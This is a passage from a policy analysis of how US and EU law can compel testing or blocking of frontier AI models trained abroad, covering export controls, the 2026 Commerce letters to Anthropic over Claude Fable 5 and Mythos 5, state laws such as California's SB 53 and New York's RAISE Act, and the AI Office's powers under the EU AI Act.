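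A more basic criticism is that the NSA helps set the standard and its director then judges models by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, though adding them would take extra time.

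I think the criticism is right, but the remedy is only partial. The research centres depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the agency whose work they were checking. Secrecy is justified here, because attackers could learn from a published hacking benchmark what the best models can do, and developers could train for the test. But it also prevents other governments from checking the result, so a British or European regulator who hears that a model fell below the American threshold cannot know what that means.

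### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia were not on CAISI's list in May, and Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign the Accord.

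The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

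An auditor working for the company could look at training anywhere the company gives it access, including at a site in the Gulf. An auditor who sees the whole business might learn about a training run that CAISI never hears of. But the company hires the auditor, and hiring one does not let the government test a model. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

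### A reporting duty that lapsed

The federal government once required companies to report on how they trained some AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, imposed this rule under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in their own red-team tests.

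None of this obliged a company to let the government run its own tests or to wait for approval, but officials could learn of a training run before it ended. Companies also had to report any very large computing cluster they acquired or built, including its location. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule that would have required quarterly reports. The proposal expressly covered the foreign branches of American companies, so an American lab could not have avoided the rule by training through a branch in Abu Dhabi.

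Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Executive Order 14409 addresses early access again, but only for cyber capabilities and only for developers that choose to take part. It does not restore the requirement to report clusters. For a lab training abroad, this requirement is the most important loss, because the cluster's location is one of the few facts that testing a copy of the model cannot reveal.

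### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later rounds of training towards that total. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

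A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from internal use. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

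California's law makes some testing compulsory indirectly. If OpenAI commits in its framework to running a particular test before release, skipping that test could violate the law. But OpenAI writes the framework, and California cannot demand a copy of the model, prescribe a test or delay a release because of a bad result.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

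Neither law exempts a model because its developer trained it abroad. California's definition depends on who trained the model and how much computing power they used, and its threshold of 10^26 operations applies wherever the training takes place. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model trained entirely in the Gulf would be covered once New Yorkers could use it, and possibly earlier if engineers in New York had helped develop it.

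A company could still challenge the laws' reach in court. California's courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state, and SB 53 has no clause about foreign training to rebut that presumption. The argument looks weak for a lab with headquarters in San Francisco, since the lab would write its framework, decide on the release and file its reports in California. The US Constitution also limits how far a state may interfere with commerce beyond its borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The pork case does not settle the matter, because courts look more closely at state laws that affect foreign trade.

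Training through a foreign subsidiary would complicate this only a little. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which stops a rich company from using a small subsidiary to escape the heavier duties. Its definition of a developer also includes whoever "initiated" the training, so a parent company that ordered the run would have difficulty denying its involvement. The state laws are more vulnerable to Congress, where Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a federal framework that would override many state AI laws.

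### Bills that would compel testing

The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. A developer that refused could not deploy its model in interstate or foreign commerce, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway. Because the penalty is tied to deployment, a developer could not avoid it by training abroad.

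The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would instead have the government license private auditors, called "independent verification organisations", to check developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the pair's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among bills that would require evaluation before deployment, but that bill addresses discrimination, not dangerous capabilities.

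A bill could instead let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove the risk when it may have had little access to the model.

Sexton argues for compulsory testing because a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and the company most likely to leave is one with something to hide. He also argues that the government already decides which models reach the public, but in an improvised way. The June order against Anthropic followed another company's report of a way around one model's safeguards, and he doubts that a similar report about an OpenAI model would have had the same result. A statutory process would at least give every developer the same rules.

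His comparison with cars, medicines and nuclear power is less convincing. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator does not approve each new model before sale. Medicines are a closer comparison, but drug trials have agreed ways to measure whether a drug works and whom it harms, and AI testing has no method as settled. The UK's AI Security Institute has doubted that even its most intensive tests could certify a model as safe. A compulsory test could therefore give the public more confidence than the science supports.

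Sexton concedes two other objections. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A president could also use the power to block models to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Private auditors might be quicker and further from politics, but the labs would pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and they would find it harder to get classified information.

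Compulsion could also make labs less cooperative. Labs now often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards removed, and a company under legal orders might hand over only what the statute required. A good statute could list the kinds of access a lab must give, but lawmakers would have to keep the list up to date. I find the case for a compulsory test stronger than the case against, provided that Congress pays for enough testers. On a budget of $10 million, testers could face a backlog if the law required labs to submit every frontier model.

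How well a testing law would work for a model trained abroad depends on what triggers the duty to test. Sexton would apply the duty to any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. That would cover French and Chinese developers as well as American ones training in the Gulf, but not models used only inside the lab. A duty on American companies from the start of training would close that gap. A duty limited to training on American soil would be the worst choice, because it would give labs a reason to move their riskiest runs abroad. The FRONTIER Act's power to intervene during development might not extend to training abroad, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless the text clearly says otherwise.

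## Can US export controls reach a model trained abroad, or stop foreigners from testing it?

Export controls are the strongest power the US government has used on a frontier model so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models, including testers as well as customers. The order's legal basis was doubtful even for a model trained in the United States. It would be weaker for one trained in Abu Dhabi, because no current US rule treats model weights as American just because they were trained on American chips.

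### How the rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

US export controls apply to an item only if it is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). Everything located in the United States is, and so are American-made items anywhere in the world. Foreign-made items are too if they contain enough controlled American content, or if a "foreign direct product rule" covers them because they were made with certain American technology. An item subject to the EAR may still not need a licence, depending on whether it is on the Commerce Department's control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will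 do with it.

The regulations cover four main kinds of transaction:

- An export sends an item out of the United States. Transmitting a file counts.
- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country.
- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

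If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague, that is a deemed export to France, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

Commerce can also send one company a private letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This "is-informed letter", as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

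### The Anthropic letters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was generally available with safeguards, while a smaller group had access to Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

Within days the government heard, reportedly from Amazon, that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it exposed were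 minor, known to the government before the release, and shared by other public models. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to have a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

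On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

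### Was there an export?

Commerce cited two provisions. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second choice odd, because Commerce used a provision about a few countries' military intelligence services to ban Canadian and Japanese nationals too, and its letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented.

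A more basic problem is that Commerce took the position, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of hosted software is not an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer leaves it. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce's position applies only if the user cannot download the software and does not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. In 2016 Commerce added that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release.

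Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign lab can reproduce much of what a model can do by using it enough, use starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code that people can barely read. Releasing source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but releasing object code is not, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. If laborious extraction does not matter for object code, it is hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot.

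The comparison is good, though distillation is more than a theoretical worry. Anthropic has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing it. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so it would justify limits on suspicious bulk use much better than it would justify a ban on one question from a French lawyer.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contained information needed to build an item that the EAR already restrict. The user plainly receives the answer, so this avoids the argument about release. However, the June letter controlled the models as a whole. It did not identify dangerous answers or the restricted items they would help someone build.

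The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, also bears on the dispute. It would let Commerce control remote access to an item whose use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters are mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority to control remote access. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. The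 bill would also apply only to items already subject to American jurisdiction, so it would not by itself bring a model trained abroad under that jurisdiction.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from sanctions imposed under emergency powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, says the company dropped the case after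 Anthropic restored access. If Commerce sent another lab a similar letter, the lab could raise the same objections but would have no precedent to cite.

The deeper a foreign tester's access to a model, the more useful the test can be, but the stronger Commerce's case for blocking it. Sending questions through an API resembles the remote use that Commerce did not restrict for years. Giving a tester the weights would transfer the technology itself, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review treat weights as the clearest case for control. Studying a model's internal states through an API falls in between, because the tester learns a good deal about how the model works without receiving the weights.

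### Are weights made in a foreign data centre American?

Suppose OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips and keeps the weights there for now. The weights could be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because OpenAI is American, because the chips are American, or because the weights later enter the United States.

US export controls probably do not reach a model trained abroad just because OpenAI is an American company. The EAR mostly apply to items, and American ownership does not make a foreign-made item American. The 2018 Act lets the government restrict some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or assisting a foreign military intelligence service. Training a general-purpose model for commercial customers would not normally count as such an activity. International law would allow Congress to write a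 broader rule based on nationality, but Congress has not done so.

Training a model on chips that are subject to the EAR does not by itself bring the model under those rules either. The chips remain subject to the EAR in Abu Dhabi, even if they came straight from a factory in Taiwan. But the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covers hardware and some related items, and does not extend to what people compute with them. If it did, a weather forecast produced on Nvidia chips in France would be subject to American export rules.

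Once OpenAI copies the weights to Virginia, that copy is subject to the EAR, like other items in the United States. Sending it abroad would be an export, and letting a foreign employee in Virginia read the weights could be a deemed export if Commerce had imposed a control on them. The copy in Abu Dhabi would remain a foreign-made item, at least on a plain reading of the rules.

Later rounds of training complicate this. If engineers fine-tune the model in Virginia and send the new weights back to the Gulf, they are exporting something made in America. If they do the same work remotely on the Gulf cluster, the weights never enter the United States. The two finished models could be identical, but Commerce would have a much stronger claim to jurisdiction over the first.

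The government has more control over what goes into the training run. A developer has to send training code and design details to the foreign site, and perhaps an earlier model to build on. If these come from the United States, sending them is an export. Commerce could use an is-informed letter to demand a licence for them before training starts, if it could show the kind of risk the rules require.

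A letter like the one of June 2026 would be harder to apply to weights that had never left Abu Dhabi. Section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR, and the developer could argue that it had none. But it might comply anyway. Anthropic shut down two flagship models within hours on a contested legal theory, and any lab with its headquarters and most of its customers in the United States would feel similar pressure.

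### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

The Biden administration tried to close this gap in its last days. On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied.

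Commerce added a separate foreign direct product rule to cover model weights made abroad (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Advanced chips were already subject to the EAR, wherever they were made. Under this rule, if a developer used those chips to produce weights above the threshold, the weights became subject to the EAR as well.

Under that rule, OpenAI's model in Abu Dhabi would have been a controlled item as soon as its training passed 10^26 operations, even if it had never been in the United States. Moving it to Paris would have been a re-export. The same would have been true of a model that an Emirati company trained on the same chips, although the developer's nationality could have affected whether the model qualified for an exception.

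Commerce acknowledged in the rule that American labs might need to build large clusters and store models abroad, and it meant to allow this under strict security conditions. Officials reviewing a licence application would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The rule would not have required officials to run dangerous-capability evaluations or developers to submit to them.

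Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it, but it did not take the legal steps needed to remove it. On 12 May 2026, a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). These events explain most of the disagreement among sources. Harvard Law Review says Commerce rescinded the rule in May 2025, Rozenshtein says Trump did so immediately on his return to office, and Mayer Brown mentions only a policy not to enforce it.

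Commerce formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce says it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the new text deletes the entry for model weights but keeps the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips. American export law therefore no longer covers the models that developers train on those chips.

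A control on model weights was still formally in force when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but Commerce would have had trouble relying on it after publicly promising not to enforce it. The control also covered copies of the weights, not questions from users, so it would not have justified cutting off public access. Mayer Brown suggests that, for a firmer legal basis in future, Commerce could define the models of concern by their technical features and list them in its holding category for new technologies. Developers would then know which models concerned the government.

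### Could a chip licence require a test?

Commerce could avoid the question of whether foreign-made weights are subject to the EAR by attaching a testing duty to the chips. Shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need an American licence, and licences can carry conditions. A testing condition might work as follows:

1. The chip seller applies for a licence to supply a particular data centre.
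2. As a condition, the cloud operator promises to accept large training runs only from developers who agree to government tests before release.
3. The operator tells Commerce when such a run begins.
4. If a developer releases a model without the test, the operator has to cut it off. If the operator fails to do so, Commerce can revoke the licence or refuse the next shipment.

No publicly known chip licence contains such a condition. One could exist, since Commerce does not normally publish individual licences, but its published rules do not call for it. The closest published requirement concerns chip testing. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling certain chips to China that include a review by an independent testing laboratory. The laboratory checks that the chips perform as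 the licence application describes and does not test models. The Bureau also requires applicants to screen remote users and to list those linked to China, Russia and several other countries.

The November 2026 rule is a better precedent. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on Commerce's measure of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. A licence is also required if the data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, because Commerce treats the change of use as a new in-country transfer. In principle, Commerce could treat a large training run by a developer that refuses testing in the same way, but it would have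 to write a new rule and defend that rule's link to national security.

A testing condition on chip licences would have gaps. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, but chips for American-based companies are exempt there if the supplier files reports. An American lab training in Malaysia might have no licence for Commerce to attach a condition to. Commerce could instead make testing a requirement for the exemption. It would also lose some leverage once the chips were installed, although a data centre that needed replacements or planned to expand would still have a reason to comply.

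The condition would also subject American labs to a compulsory test if they trained in Abu Dhabi but not if they trained in Texas, where no federal law requires one. Some labs might respond by moving their riskiest training runs back to the United States. Washington might well welcome that, but the models would then not have to be tested.

### Blocking and testing

A licence requirement can block the transfer of a model, but it does not give officials the right to examine the model. The June letter did not require Anthropic to hand over the weights, share its own test results or supply a version without safeguards. American government testers still needed the company's consent to test the model, as they do under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409.

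The letter may have hindered safety work. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models until the partial exemption two weeks later, and Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include the researchers best able to fix the flaw. It also covered foreign evaluators, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that officials used export controls because they were the only legal tool immediately available, and that the ban on foreigners was a consequence of that choice.

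The threat of a block can still persuade a developer to give testers access. Anthropic got its models back after promising to work with the government on future releases, and the next developer to receive a letter might offer a full round of testing to avoid a shutdown. But the outcome would depend on a private negotiation, and a lab that thought Commerce would lose in court could offer very little.

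*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the letter arrived. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model, but on the basis of an outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions. In June the government blocked the model because of a jailbreak report whose importance the two sides disputed. No outside body had to assess the model before the ban began or ended.

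Blocking an export is also least useful when the model is already abroad. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence to keep weights in Virginia from reaching Abu Dhabi. But if the developer had trained the model in Abu Dhabi, a refusal would not bring the weights to the United States or let an American tester see them.

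## What can the European Union require of a model trained elsewhere?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law that requires developers to test frontier models. The AI Act of 2024 covers the most powerful models that companies offer in Europe, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to them and run its own tests. The duties depend on whether a model is on the EU market, not on where it was trained, so the EU has strong powers after a European release, but its powers before then are uncertain.

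### The market and the server

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the market in the EU, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this rule. According to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, a copy with the definitions written in, a "provider" is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If OpenAI hired an Emirati company to carry out a training run, OpenAI would still be the provider. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, even for free.

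The EU has long regulated physical products in the same way. It sets safety requirements for toys sold in Europe but does not regulate the foreign factories that make them. For AI models, developers could easily have avoided a rule based on server location by training abroad, and such a rule would have put European data centres at a disadvantage. A rule based on sales also mostly avoids the difficulty of enforcing EU law on another state's territory.

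The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They are not binding, but they guide its enforcement. A company can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a chatbot or a phone app. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds internal uses that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A lab that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Berlin could therefore fall under the rules. If it used the model only for its own research in California, it would have a good argument that the rules did not apply, although the Commission might reply that the research was essential to the lab's products.

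A developer that wants to stay outside the Act has to explicitly exclude the EU from its model's market. Otherwise it remains responsible when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. If the developer does exclude the EU and a German company uses the model in a European product anyway, the guidelines treat the German company as the provider. That company would then have to run the tests, even though it might not have a version of the model without safeguards or know much about how the developer trained it.

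### What a provider has to do

A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Further duties can apply above 10^25 operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act presumes that a model above this second threshold has "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

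The higher threshold, 10^25 operations, is no longer very high. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days. The first 200 megawatts of data centre capacity planned for Abu Dhabi could reach it within days. The threshold in California's law is ten times as high.

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

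- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU.
- Record serious incidents and report them.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The last duty is the only one where the data centre matters much. A provider that kept its weights in Abu Dhabi would have to secure that site to European standards. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could ask how it did so.

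Under the Act, the provider tests the model, keeps the records and decides whether to release it. It does not need a licence or a government test first. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model, which gives the Commission a local contact.

### The code of practice

Most of the detail on testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined.

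Before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office. The report describes the model and its development, the risks the company looked for, the tests it ran, and the safeguards it chose, and it includes samples of the test results. Under the code, every signatory has to examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could change that judgment.

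Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators, and they need not come from a government. The AI Office can therefore learn a good deal from the model report about a model trained in the Gulf, but most of the report is the developer's own account.

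A company that has not signed the code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the code. They also say that the AI Office may send non-signatories more questions and requests for access, since it will know less about how they work. Meta refused to sign, so it does not have to follow the code's format but has more to explain to the AI Office.

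The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance with the law. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the testing duties for models or the articles that let the Commission enforce them.

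### The AI Office's powers, in order

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can start by requesting the records that a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission has to state the purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer in each request. Before making a request, the AI Office may talk to the provider in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

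The AI Office can test the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts, and the Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

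The wording of Article 92 could cover most of what testers want, such as a version without safeguards, the filters' responses or the chance to fine-tune the model. But it does not mention model weights, and a provider could argue that an API is enough. The Commission has to set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations in separate rules. The provider has to supply access no matter where its servers are.

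*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These harsher measures need only be "necessary and appropriate" and do not depend on an evaluation, though a provider would surely go to court over a recall made without one.

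A provider can also offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This might be the easiest way for the EU to get early access to future models, because a company under pressure could promise it as part of a settlement. Anthropic made similar promises to the US Commerce Department in June.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to a model or ignoring an information request, even if it has broken no other rule.

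All these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties had already applied to new models for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until then. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is a small team to test every frontier model in depth, so the Office will have to choose which models to test or pay outside experts.

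News coverage in August went further than the law. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release. None of the articles on the Commission's powers mentions unreleased models, and how far each power extends to them is a matter of interpretation:

| Power | Before the model is on the EU market |
|---|---|
| Request information | Plausible if the company already sells another model in the EU and the questions concern its compliance |
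| Evaluate the model and obtain access | Doubtful, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in development |
| Demand risk reduction | Doubtful, because an evaluation has to come first |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | A restriction might stop a planned launch; there is nothing yet to withdraw or recall |
| Fine | Only for breaking a duty that already applies |

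The Omnibus added another set of powers, which apply to AI systems, the finished products such as chatbots. If a company builds such a product on its own model, the AI Office can now enter its premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. These powers cover only premises in the Union, so the Office could not use them to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi. They are also for enforcing the rules on AI systems, not the testing duties for models. Still, officials inspecting a lab's Dublin office could find documents about a training run in the Gulf, and the Omnibus allows them to use what they find for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

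### ENISA and Mythos 5

The EU's first prominent effort to examine a restricted American model relied on negotiation. On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesman announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report, adds that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners in June, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

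The US licence requirement for foreign users in June explains at most 18 days of the delay. For about the last five weeks, the Commission had its new powers and could have tried to demand access under Article 92, at least if the model was on the EU market. It is unclear whether any of the first partners approved for Mythos 5 were European. But Fable 5 was the same underlying model, so if Anthropic was selling it in Europe, the Commission had a good case that the model was on the EU market and that the AI Office could ask for the version with fewer safeguards.

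There is no sign that the Commission made this demand. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and the access went to ENISA, which has no enforcement powers under the AI Act. The Commission's new powers may still have helped, since a company is more likely to agree to what an official could soon order. The choice of ENISA suggests that the tests concern hacking, so they may provide little evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

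### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

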